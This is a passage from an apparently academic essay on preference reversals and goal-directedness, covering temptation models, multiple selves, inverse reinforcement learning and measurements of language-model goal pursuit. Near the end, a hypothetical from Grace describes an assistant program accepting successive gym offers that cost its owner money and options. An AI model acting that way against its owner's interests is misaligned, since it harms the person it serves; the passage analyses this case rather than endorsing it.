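The three numbers in the last example come from a theory of temptation by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. Their paper *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001) describes a woman who wants a vegetarian lunch when she thinks about it in the morning but will crave a hamburger at noon. She might choose a vegetarian restaurant to avoid the craving, or go somewhere that serves both and resist. In the morning she is choosing between menus, meaning sets of options from which she will choose later, and Gul and Pesendorfer assign the numbers to these menus.

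Each option x has a commitment value u(x), which is its value when it is the only option, and a temptation value v(x). The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(x)

where each maximum is over the options in A. At noon the woman takes the option with the highest u + v. The amount by which its temptation value falls short of the highest on the menu is the cost of self-control.

Let the larger reward have u = 10 and v = 0, and the smaller one u = 6 and v = 5.

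| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value of menu | What the agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger reward only | 10 | 0 | 10 | The larger |
| Smaller reward only | 11 | 5 | 6 | The smaller |
| Both | 11 | 5 | 6 | The smaller |

The agent takes the smaller reward from the pair because 6 + 5 is more than 10 + 0. The pair is therefore worth 6 to it, and the larger reward alone is worth 10. If each unit it pays lowers its utility by 1, it will pay up to 4 units to have the smaller reward taken off the menu.

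In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, it would be sensible for a sophisticated agent to pay to remove the option of taking the 60, which looked like a mistake in the last section. Resisting the smaller reward would lower the agent's utility by 5, to 5, while giving in would leave it at 6. Paying one unit to make the larger reward the only option would leave it at 9. The agent ranks these outcomes the same way in advance and at the moment of choice, so its preferences never change.

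The agent would resist a weaker temptation. If the smaller reward's v were 3 instead of 5, its u + v would be 9, below the larger reward's 10, and the agent would take the larger reward from the pair. The pair would then be worth 10 − 3 = 7. The agent would still give something up to remove the temptation, but it would rather have both options than only the smaller one.

Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a formula of this kind represents preferences over menus exactly when those preferences satisfy four axioms. Three are versions of the usual axioms of expected utility. The fourth, set betweenness, requires that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B. An ordinary agent judges a menu by its best option, so the combined menu is as good as A. Set betweenness also allows the options added from B to make the combined menu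 worse than A.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, apply the theory to the standard experiment. Someone who chooses between the two rewards in advance is committed to her choice, so nothing tempts her when the smaller reward falls due. If she chooses on that day instead, she is tempted by the smaller reward because she can take it immediately. The same u and v can therefore produce patient choices in advance and impatient ones on the day. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that this explanation works only if the early choice is binding. If people could borrow against the larger reward, both this theory and theories of changing preferences predict that they would take whichever reward is worth more at the market rate of interest, whenever they chose.

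It is hard to tell from choices alone whether someone's preferences change or she is tempted. Gul and Pesendorfer show that when there are finitely many options and no chance is involved, their model can reproduce every choice of a sophisticated agent with changing preferences by making temptation so strong that the agent always gives in. The reverse isn't true, because an agent with changing preferences never loses utility by resisting temptation. When they wrote, they knew of no experimental evidence about this kind of self-control.

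They do offer some indirect evidence from savings. A house is harder to spend than a bank balance, so it can help its owner save. But someone whose preferences change can undo this effect by spending a little more from the bank, if they keep any spare money there. The model of changing preferences therefore predicts that people will hold only liquid assets or only illiquid ones. In the temptation model, locking up some wealth reduces the strain of not spending it, so people may hold both. Many homeowners have bank accounts, which favours the temptation model, though they may keep that money for emergencies.

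The theory can't describe a naive agent, who expects to take the larger reward and so values the pair at 10 in advance, but then takes the smaller. In the formula, the pair is worth 10 only if the smaller reward is no more tempting than the larger one, and in that case she would take the larger. A single utility function over menus can therefore describe an agent only if she foresees what she will do.

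The theory also assumes that only the most tempting option on a menu matters. Gul and Pesendorfer mention that temptations might add up. If resisting cake and resisting ice cream are each tiring, a menu with both might be worse than a menu with only one of them, which set betweenness forbids. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that this axiom excludes plausible kinds of temptation and propose weaker conditions. Noor and Takeoka (2015), in *Menu-Dependent Self-Control*, argue that a person's ability to resist may depend on what else is available. Someone might choose water over wine, but choose wine when whisky is also available. An agent that maximizes a fixed u + v wouldn't do this, because adding whisky can't change how it ranks water and wine.

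Where the axioms hold, this approach gives one function that covers both days and makes predictions, so it describes behaviour much better than Shah's recipe. Whether it also identifies a lasting set of aims depends on whether the agent finds it hard to resist temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer define temptation in terms of choice (an option is a temptation if the agent would rather not have it available), so their theorem doesn't show what the agent feels.

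### A true preference beneath the errors

Another approach keeps the ordinary rewards and treats some of the choices as mistakes. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. Economists who use it try to work out what a person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly, and treat the result as her true preferences. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who made the approach popular, count a decision as an error if the person wouldn't have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

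One version of the method estimates the size of the error and removes it. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal by Han Bleichrodt and colleagues for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers violate expected utility theory. The doctor fits a model that includes the patient's apparent biases, sets the biases to zero and uses the adjusted model to choose the treatment.

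We could purify the quasi-hyperbolic agent in the same way, by treating its β of 0.5 as an error and setting it to 1. It would then value the 100 at 90.3 on day 10 and choose it over the 60. But the agent's choices show only that it gives extra weight to immediate rewards, not that doing so is an error. The hyperbolic agent is even harder to correct, because one constant, k, produces both its patient and its impatient choices.

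Removing failures of self-control doesn't help us choose between the rankings either. We can say that the woman with the wine lacks self-control at seven only if we already assume that her preference for sobriety should be in control. Krügel and Uhl object to treating either the earlier or the later preference as the true one, and their objection applies here.

Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent reasons perfectly and has consistent preferences about everything, and the shell accounts for the person's mistakes. Economists describe the shell in detail but offer no psychology of the inner agent. They take its consistency for granted, although consistent choice needs explaining as much as inconsistent choice.

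To test the assumption, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all available information. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, and he feels the same pull as Joe toward whatever is at the front of the counter, he can follow it without breaking any principle of reasoning. His choices would then depend on the display, as Joe's do.

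A defender might reply that a fully rational person must have a complete ranking. SuperReasoner could complete its ranking by making up a preference between cake and fruit, but we would learn nothing about Joe from that, because he never made up such a preference. The reply also depends on the axiom of completeness, the most disputed of the four.

Some choices are clearly mistakes. Infante and colleagues give the example of people who pay more for the same electricity because the tariffs confuse them. We can call this an error because prices have an objective order, while cake and fruit do not. Infante and colleagues also allow that it may be reasonable to model a drug user who keeps trying and failing to quit as having a far-sighted system and an impulsive one. The woman with the wine resembles this drug user because she prefers sobriety at most times and regrets drinking. Her preference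 and regret are a good reason to help her stay sober, and we can recognize them from what she says and feels without supposing that she has a hidden and complete utility function.

If purification worked, it would show that one lasting set of aims lies behind the person's inconsistent choices. The objection seems strong enough to block that conclusion in general. Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, which they call regularisation. A doctor may adjust a patient's answers to fit a usable model without claiming that the patient had the adjusted preferences all along.

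### A sequence of selves

We could instead give the agent a different utility function at each time. Economists who follow Strotz often describe such an agent as a series of selves, each with its own preferences, who play a game with one another. The self on day 0 wants the 100 and the self on day 10 wants the 60.

This description fits the 60-or-100 agent without relabelling any outcomes or dismissing any choices, but strictly speaking it requires a new self each day. The agent prefers the 100 on both day 0 and day 8, but on day 0 it would accept a 71% chance of the 100 in place of a certain 60, and on day 8 it would want a chance above 90%. These preferences among gambles require different utility functions. All the functions follow from one formula with one value of k, so an observer who knows the formula can predict what each self will want.

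One poster in the discussion of cups and paperclips suggests that the agent might see itself as two agents, a cup-loving one that ends with the year and a paperclip-loving one that begins then. The first would happily use up the second's resources to make a few more cups, as the young nobleman in the last section signs away part of his older self's inheritance.

Gul and Pesendorfer, who favour their own menu model, list several problems with the multiple-selves model. When the future has no fixed end, the game between the selves usually has many solutions, so the model may not predict a single course of action. The model also makes it hard to say what is good for the agent. Removing the option of taking the 60 helps the self on day 0 and harms the self on day 10, so it can never be a clear improvement. In the menu model, removing a temptation simply makes the agent better off. This second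 problem counts against the multiple-selves model only if there is a clear answer to what is good for the agent, and for the nobleman there may not be.

Treating the agent as a sequence of selves allows some utility function to fit the agent at each moment, but it doesn't imply that the person is literally several people. The selves may share a body, memories and most of their tastes, and disagree only about when a reward should come.

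### Combining goals that discount differently

An agent can also reverse its preferences because it has two goals and discounts them at different rates. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of a procrastinator who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and loses half its value with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 and keeps 90% of its value with each day of delay. The agent adds the values of the two goals.

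| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent repeats the calculation and reaches the same conclusion, so it plays every day, which is the worst plan in the table. Each goal is discounted exponentially and would never produce a reversal on its own, just as neither of the two business partners would have reversed alone, although their firm did.

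The agent reverses because the relative weights it gives play and work change from one day to the next. Today it weights the two goals equally, but it counts tomorrow's play half as much as today's and tomorrow's work 90% as much. To stick to its plan, it would have to weight play and work in the ratio 0.5 to 0.9 when tomorrow comes. Instead it weights them equally again. The ratio stays the same from one day to the next only if both goals have the same discount rate.

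Pitis turns this into an impossibility theorem. The agent's combined preferences must satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, be consistent over time, and rank two options equally whenever they serve every goal equally well. If each goal affects the result and the goals may have any discount rates, no method of combining them can meet these requirements when the reward for an action depends only on the present situation.

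The conditions can all hold if the reward also depends on the past. Pitis's rule multiplies each goal's weight by its discount factor after every step. After one day of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Playing for another day before working is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, and starting work at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent starts work, as it planned. It has to remember only one extra number for each goal, not its whole history.

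Pitis's function and Shah's both depend on history, but Pitis's follows a definite rule and so makes predictions. However, it describes an agent that no longer reverses. The procrastinator who goes back to equal weights every morning is still a sequence of selves. Pitis offers the rule mainly to people who design artificial agents, such as a household robot that serves a husband and wife who differ in patience.

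The rule also lets the first day's preferences control all later days. After ten days, play has less than 0.3% of its original weight relative to work, and the agent will keep working even if it would by then enjoy an occasional day off. Pitis therefore suggests letting the influence of past weights fade. In one example, the agent gradually comes to value occasional play during the first ten days. If it keeps strictly to the original weights, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.20 as judged on the first day. If the old weights fade slowly, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth slightly less, 3.105. Fading makes the agent a little less consistent but lets its later preferences count.

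## Whether an incoherent agent can be modelled as goal-seeking

Shah's recipe produces a utility function for any behaviour, including that of a robot that only twitches. But the robot twitches the same way whether someone blocks its path, moves it to another room or puts a battery charger in front of it, so nobody could predict its movements by asking what it was trying to bring about.

A dieter who lapses has preferences that are not coherent over time, but she still pursues goals. On Monday she plans to go without dessert all week and gives away her biscuits. On Wednesday she orders cheesecake, and if the restaurant has run out, she asks what other desserts it has. An observer who knows what she wants at each point can predict what she will do when something gets in her way.

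An agent can even have conflicting preferences at a single time and still seek goals. Kim's *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality* describes an experiment in which students compared imaginary job offers. Most preferred $36,500 with 5 days' holiday to $31,500 with 15 days. But when researchers asked what salary would make a job with 5 days' holiday as good as the $31,500 job, most named a figure above $36,500, which implies the opposite ranking. Psychologists also call this a preference reversal, though it comes from the form of the question rather than the passing of time. No single ranking fits the students' answers, but we can still safely predict that they would turn down a job with both less pay and less holiday.

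Kim concludes that we should ask for coherence only within a particular decision and relative to the goal at stake. To be coherent across all decisions, a person would need preferences about every possible state of the world in complete detail, and no human can consider such states. In his account, people are rational to varying degrees. It can therefore describe the dieter, who is fairly good at both getting dessert and avoiding it.

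### Goals as a way of predicting

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two ways of predicting what something will do. An observer who takes the physical stance uses the thing's construction and the laws of physics. One who takes the intentional stance treats it "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires, and works out what such an agent would do.

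The physical stance works better for a falling stone, because supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls along a parabola. The intentional stance works better for the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves, because a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. Dennett's borderline case is the thermostat, for which "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. Ackoff, by contrast, classed the thermostat as merely state-maintaining.

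Dennett's observer assumes that the agent is rational, but can still predict the behaviour of someone whose preferences conflict, because a prediction can succeed even when that assumption is not exactly true. The neighbour who supposes that the woman wants wine at seven can predict that she will look for the corkscrew, whatever she wanted at breakfast.

Prediction also helps to answer Shah. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, an online reply to his essay, accepts that some utility function fits the twitching robot, but denies that using one is a good way to predict the robot. A computer program could predict the robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Another could model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement and pick the one that scores highest under Shah's function. The second program would be much longer and no more accurate.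 On this view, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it treats it as maximizing expected utility.

The same reply offers a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if treating it as having goals is your best way to predict it. You could in principle work out a chess program's next move by hand from its code, but you would do better to ask what you would play if you wanted to win. The reply adds that the details of expected utility may not matter, and that it may be enough for the system to have something like preferences and a reasonably accurate picture of the world. An agent whose preferences reverse could then still count as goal-directed.

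Shah objected that many people without technical training predict their laptops best by assuming the laptop has goals, yet they need not worry that it will take over the world. This objection works against the looser version of the definition, which depends on what the observer knows. It works less well against the version about the shortest program, since an owner's ignorance doesn't change how short a description of the laptop could be. Shah was also mainly concerned with danger. One reply was that the definition should count a mouse as goal-directed without implying that mice are dangerous. On this view, a system is more dangerous the better it is, according to the best model of it, at achieving its goals.

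Other critics doubt that we can ever understand an agent's goals from its behaviour alone. They compare utility to health points in a computer game. One can prove theorems about health points within the game, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but an engineer who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about how livers work. These critics think we need to know about the concepts and desires inside the agent, and nobody yet has a good account of which internal features count as preferences.

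This point is strong for new situations, where two agents with identical records may behave differently. It matters less to the neighbour, who wants to know what the woman will do on an ordinary evening.

### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between the two stances into a calculation. They imagined a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and an observer who sees only its path. If the triangle is a device, its next move depends on its last move and on what is in the square ahead. If it is an agent, it wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a shortest route there, with some chance of error at each step. The observer starts with even odds between the two kinds, considers many possible devices and agents, and works out how probable the path would be under each kind.

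The table gives the results for five paths. Each score is the negative natural logarithm of a probability, so lower is better. A difference of 7 means that the path is about 1,100 times as probable under one description as under the other.

| Path | Score as a device | Score as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
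| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns toward another | 64.5 | 92.1 with a fixed goal, 30.3 if the goal can change |

The triangle that wasted 30 steps still scored better as an agent than as a device, so the method doesn't require efficiency. The last path, where the triangle changes direction, is the most relevant to preference reversals. If the observer considers only agents with one lasting goal, the change looks like a long series of mistakes, and the triangle seems more like a device. If the observer allows the goal to change occasionally, the agent description fits much better. Orseau and colleagues conclude that something can switch goals and still count as an agent, as long as it switches rarely.

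The model gives each possible change in the triangle's goal a probability, which falls as the path gets longer, but it doesn't explain why the goal changes. A hyperbolic discounter changes its goal for a reason that an observer can learn, so a better description of its behaviour should be available.

### Scoring the 60-or-100 agent

We can compare three descriptions of the 60-or-100 agent in the same way. The agent names a reward every morning. It names the 100 nine times, from day 0 to day 8, and takes the 60 on day 10. We leave out day 9, when it is indifferent. Suppose an agent with a given goal names the reward that suits the goal 90% of the time and the other reward 10% of the time. A description's score is then the product of 0.9 for each answer it gets right and 0.1 for each answer it gets wrong.

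| Description | Answers it gets right | Probability of all ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the 100 | 9 | 0.039 |
| Wants the 60 | 1 | 0.0000000009 |
| Wants reward, discounted hyperbolically with k = 0.5 | 10 | 0.35 |
| Names a reward by tossing a coin | Not applicable | 0.001 |

The crude description "wants the 100" predicts the agent's answers much better than the coin does, but it is wrong on the only day when the agent can act. The hyperbolic description makes the answers nine times as probable as "wants the 100" does.

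The comparison is a little unfair, because the hyperbolic description used a value of k the observer might not know. Any k between one third and 1 gives the same ten answers. A lower k implies that the agent will wait on day 10, and a higher k that it will already prefer the 60 on day 8, so each gives one wrong answer. If the observer considers every k from 0 to 2 equally likely, the average score is 0.14, which is still 3.7 times that of "wants the 100". After three such offers with the same answers, the advantage would be about 244 to 1.

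The result also depends on what counts as a mistake. Orseau and colleagues treat every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Their formula therefore gives "wants the 100" and "wants the 60" the same score, 1 in 110, because an agent that wants the 60 and errs nine times out of ten would give the same answers as one that wants the 100 and errs once in ten. The hyperbolic description scores 1 in 11. An observer can prefer "wants the 100" to "wants the 60" only by assuming that agents usually choose in line with their goals.

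A simple device also fits all ten answers. It chooses the later reward until the earlier one is about a day away, then switches to the earlier one. The observer can tell this device from the hyperbolic agent only by changing the offer. If the later reward is 130, the agent waits for it, while the device still takes the 60. If the later reward is 50, the agent chooses the 60 from the start, while the device chooses the 50 for over a week. The agent's behaviour depends on the size of the rewards, as one would expect of something that seeks them.

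A device that calculates the hyperbolic formula would always make the same choices as the agent. A description of what the agent wants would then be no shorter than a description of the calculation, much as with the thermostat. But the agent is still easy to predict by supposing that it wants reward and wants it soon. In that sense it is goal-seeking, although it seeks a different reward on day 10 from the one it sought on day 0.

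### Inferring goals from inconsistent choices

So far, the observer has known which goals to test. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* tackles the harder problem of inferring a person's utilities and her inconsistency together. The method uses a family of imaginary planners, each with utilities for the possible outcomes, beliefs about the world, a discount constant k and some random noise in its choices. Some planners don't discount, some discount and plan naively, and others discount and plan with foresight. A computer calculates how probable the observed actions would be for each planner, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each planner is given those actions.

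The calculations for the naive and sophisticated planners differ only in the delay used to predict a later choice. The naive planner keeps counting the delay from today, while the sophisticated planner resets it to zero.

In the main example, Alice is looking for somewhere to eat. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. If she had simply wanted doughnuts, she would have gone to another branch that was closer to where she started, and if she had simply wanted the café, she would have kept walking.

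Suppose that she is naive, that k is 1, and that she starts 2 steps from the nearer doughnut shop and 5 from the café. The second doughnut shop, which she passes, is 2 steps from the café. When she set out, she preferred the café to the nearer doughnut shop, so the café's utility divided by 6 exceeded the doughnut's divided by 3. The café is therefore worth more than twice as much to her as a doughnut. At the door of the second shop, she preferred the doughnut at its full utility to the café at a third of its own, so the café is worth less than three times as much as a doughnut.

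The range depends on k. If k is 0.5, the café must be worth between 1.75 and 2 times as much as a doughnut. If k is 0.25 or less, no utilities fit her route, and the observer would have to attribute it to noise. The observer can therefore learn something about her impatience as well as her tastes from her route.

Beth has similar preferences but plans with foresight, so she takes a longer route that avoids the second shop. If the detour is 7 steps and k is 1, the café must be worth at least 2.7 times as much to her as a doughnut, or she would have gone to the nearer shop. It must also be worth less than three times as much, or she could have walked past the second shop without going in.

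False beliefs could explain the same routes. Alice may not have known about the nearer doughnut shop. Beth may have been heading for a noodle shop on the longer route, found it closed and settled for the café. The method assigns a probability to each of these explanations.

The researchers compared the results with people's judgments in three experiments. In one, 120 people first saw the walker choose the café twice, then rated explanations for either Alice's or Beth's route. They rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it highest. In another, 71 people saw one of the routes without this background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than inconsistency, and the three most common kinds of explanation were the three that the method favoured.

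In the third experiment, 50 people saw a walker who went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once, visiting the café after Beth's detour. A method that ignored inconsistency would infer that the walker preferred doughnuts. The researchers' method gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the people thought so too. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because 54% of 50 people is not reliably different from half, and the share of people who choose an answer is not the same kind of quantity as a probability. The first experiment better supports the claim that people readily see goals in inconsistent behaviour.

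An observer who knows exactly how someone discounts may still be unable to tell what would be best for her. Skalse and Abate (2024) use the example of a gym in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Joining costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and the benefit one step later is worth 30. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 in advance. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. A naive person joins and never exercises, a resolute one joins and exercises, and a sophisticated one doesn't join.

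Now suppose the benefit were only 10. The sophisticated person would still stay away. But without discounting, joining and exercising would be worth 13 in the original case and −7 in this one. An adviser who wanted to correct her impatience could not tell from her choices whether to recommend the gym.

Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity remains in almost any finite task, even if the observer has unlimited data and knows how often the person makes each choice. The observer can still predict what she will do in the task he has watched, but he may be unable to say what she would do, or should do, if she discounted differently.

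### Whether behaviour can separate goals from errors

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a more general result. It describes a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, paired with a planner, which turns what she wants into actions and contains all her skill and biases. An observer sees only the actions, and many pairs produce the same actions. Four such pairs fit the 60-or-100 agent.

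| What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Reward | It picks whichever option is best after hyperbolic discounting |
| Nothing | It follows the formula regardless of what it wants |
| To name exactly the reward that it does name each day | It picks the best option without error |
| To avoid reward | It picks whichever option is worst after hyperbolic discounting |

The first pair is the one most people would accept. The third uses Shah's function. The fourth reverses both the wants and the planning, so the changes cancel out. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her for longer can't help identify her reward function.

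Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we cannot rule out the strange pairs as needlessly complicated. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Take the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. Applying its planner to its reward function gives the behaviour, and this takes only a short extra piece of program.
2. So a program for the behaviour alone is at most slightly longer than the program for the simplest pair.
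3. From the behaviour, another short piece of program builds the pair that wants nothing, or the pair that wants exactly what it does.
4. Therefore these strange pairs are among the simplest that fit.

The pair with everything reversed needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the sensible pair. The argument requires a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible pair had a very short name. Measuring running time as well as length doesn't distinguish the two pairs either.

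Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complicated than the strange ones. They point out that a sensible account of a person would have to specify exactly how strong each of her biases is, and that people disagree about what counts as a bias. Their argument is plausible for people, but much less so for the 60-or-100 agent, whose sensible pair fits in a single line.

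The result bears more on what an agent's goals are than on whether it has any. All four pairs in the table lead to the same predictions, so an observer who only wants to predict the agent can use whichever is most convenient. An assistant who wants to help the agent has to choose between them, because it should offer more reward to an agent that wants reward and take some away from one that wants to avoid it.

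To make this choice, the assistant needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or how rational they are, which observation can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People seem to share many of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. The restaurant example relies on the assumptions that walkers usually pick what they value more and that their systematic errors come from discounting and false beliefs. Another approach is to study someone's mistakes on tasks where her goal is already known and assume she makes similar mistakes elsewhere.

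Information about how the agent works can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, this time at a poker table with an excellent hand. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds one particular pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She decides to call, which is consistent with two aims that are opposites in this hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to please him by losing and have judged from his manner that he will probably win.

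If Alice were a computer program, we could inspect her code to identify her goal. She is pursuing money if the code estimates the odds from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, but pursuing Bob if it estimates them from his behaviour and calls when she is likely to lose. This method works only if the variable labelled as the chance of winning actually represents it, and the parts of a human brain have no such labels.

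These replies work well against the stranger pairs, since few people would object to assuming that agents don't systematically choose what they like least. An uncontroversial assumption is harder to find for the woman with the wine. The method in the restaurant example treats the undiscounted utilities as what the walker really values and the discounting as a bias. Applied to the woman, it would count her evening choice as the error because the researchers had built that judgment into the method. Krügel and Uhl's objection to picking one of her two preferences as the true one still stands.

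### The blue-minimizing robot

A more radical doubt is that people may not have goals at all. In a well-known thought experiment, a robot with a camera and a laser is programmed to fire at anything blue in the camera's image. Onlookers conclude that it wants to rid the world of blue. But if someone puts a filter over the camera so that blue things look green, the robot stops firing and does nothing to remove the filter. The onlookers invented the goal to explain a programmed behaviour. Sceptics suggest that people may likewise act on urges triggered by situations and habitually describe the resulting behaviour as the pursuit of goals.

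One way to tell an urge from a goal is to imagine two buttons, one that brings about what the person wants and one that removes the desire for it. A dieter with an urge to eat a biscuit would not want to press a button that put it straight into his stomach, but would gladly press one that removed the urge. A child who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made her one, but would refuse to press one that removed the wish, because then she would never go into space.

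By this test, the 60-or-100 agent has a goal on day 10. It would refuse to press a button that removed its preference for the 60, because it would then lose the 60, which it values more than the 100. On day 0 it would have pressed the button. The woman with the wine is harder to classify. If at seven she would gladly lose her desire for wine, the desire looks like an urge. If she would defend it because she now thinks a pleasant evening is worth a headache, it looks more like a goal, though a short-lived one.

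The test can therefore show that some of what people do is less purposeful than it looks, but not that they have no goals. If "having goals" means satisfying the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms at every moment and ranking outcomes the same way throughout life, then probably nobody has any. But it is easier to reject that definition than to deny that people have goals, because anyone who investigates the question is trying to find something out. If trying is only a convenient fiction, believing may be one too. A definition based on prediction avoids this problem. It excludes the robot, which doesn't respond to obstacles as it would if it wanted less blue, and includes the dieter who asks for the menu when the cheesecake is gone.

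### Measurements on language models

Researchers have begun to measure how far language models pursue the goals people give them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate this from how capable a model is. They define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

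Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random choices give 15 cm on average, the model could reach 18 cm given how well it measures, and it actually reaches 17 cm, it scores 2/3. A model that measures badly still scores 1 if it builds the tallest tower its measuring ability allows.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all of which now have successors. Each task used three to five simulated blocks. Measurements were off by about 10%, so a careful model would measure each block several times. To estimate each model's ability, the researchers first asked it only to find the height of one block. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it built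 a poor tower without doing so.

Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

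These results fit the view that pursuing a goal is a matter of degree, but they are weaker evidence about coherence. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far models pursued the goal in the prompt, and a model that stops measuring too soon may be following another aim from its training, such as finishing quickly. They also didn't ask a model to rank the same two rewards, due on different dates, as the nearer one approached, so their experiments could not reveal a preference reversal.

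*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with evidence from inside the model. The agent's performance changed with the difficulty of the task but held up well when the researchers altered the task without making it harder. Irrelevant cues that resembled goals also affected it. The researchers then used probes, simple programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity, to look for information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned. Such evidence could help answer the objection that behaviour alone is not enough to show that an agent has goals, although a model can contain information about a goal without using it to guide what it does.

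## Whether agents are pushed toward consistency over time

An agent whose preferences conflict can still pursue goals, but the conflict leaves it worse off, and an agent that notices this may try to resolve the conflict. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) uses this idea to answer Shah. She accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function. But she argues that an agent can be internally incoherent even when a utility function fits everything it does, and that such an agent has a reason to change.

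In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing that the owner will use the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could suppose that the program likes accepting offers. But if it wants the owner to have a good membership and to keep her money, and weighs these aims differently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change how it chooses, because it wants to save her money.

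The argument can be set out as follows.

1. An agent has preferences that are distinct from its behaviour, and they conflict.
2. The conflict makes it lose things it wants.
3. It can detect this and trace the loss to its preferences.
4. The loss is large enough to be worth the trouble of a repair.
5. It treats the loss as a reason to change its preferences.
6. It is able to change them.
7. Therefore it will probably become more coherent.

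The first premise rules out things that have no preferences. To show that preferences can differ when behaviour doesn't, Grace describes two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. We expect the second car to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

The next four premises can each fail. AI Impacts notes that an agent may be unable to see a flaw that depends on how all its preferences fit together, or may rarely meet anyone who could exploit it. An agent with cyclic preferences might conclude that losing money is good, since each exchange that led to the loss was good. Grace herself says it isn't clear that an incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to reform, though she guesses that many do.

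Grace also expects that becoming more coherent would leave an agent much as it was. If it is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will more likely settle on twelve than develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. It will waste less and so pursue its old aims more effectively. Designers who want a useful product, and competition from more coherent agents, could also push agents toward coherence. Nobody knows how strong these pressures are. Grace points out that they haven't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, though machines may be easier to alter.

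### The direction of the pressure

The 60-or-100 agent doesn't obviously meet the first premise, because its preferences never conflict at any one moment. Grace says an agent that values red balls more on Tuesdays is under no obvious pressure from within, since it can consistently care about the day. A reversal is more like her example of a company with three chief executives in turn, each of whom undoes the previous one's policies.

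The fifth premise is easier to defend for a reversal than for a cycle. On day 0, a sophisticated agent foresees that it will take the 60, so it would give up as much as 4.3 units to change its preferences for day 10. On day 10, however, it does not wish it had made that change. The agent has a reason to make its preferences agree, but on each day it is a reason to adopt that day's ranking.

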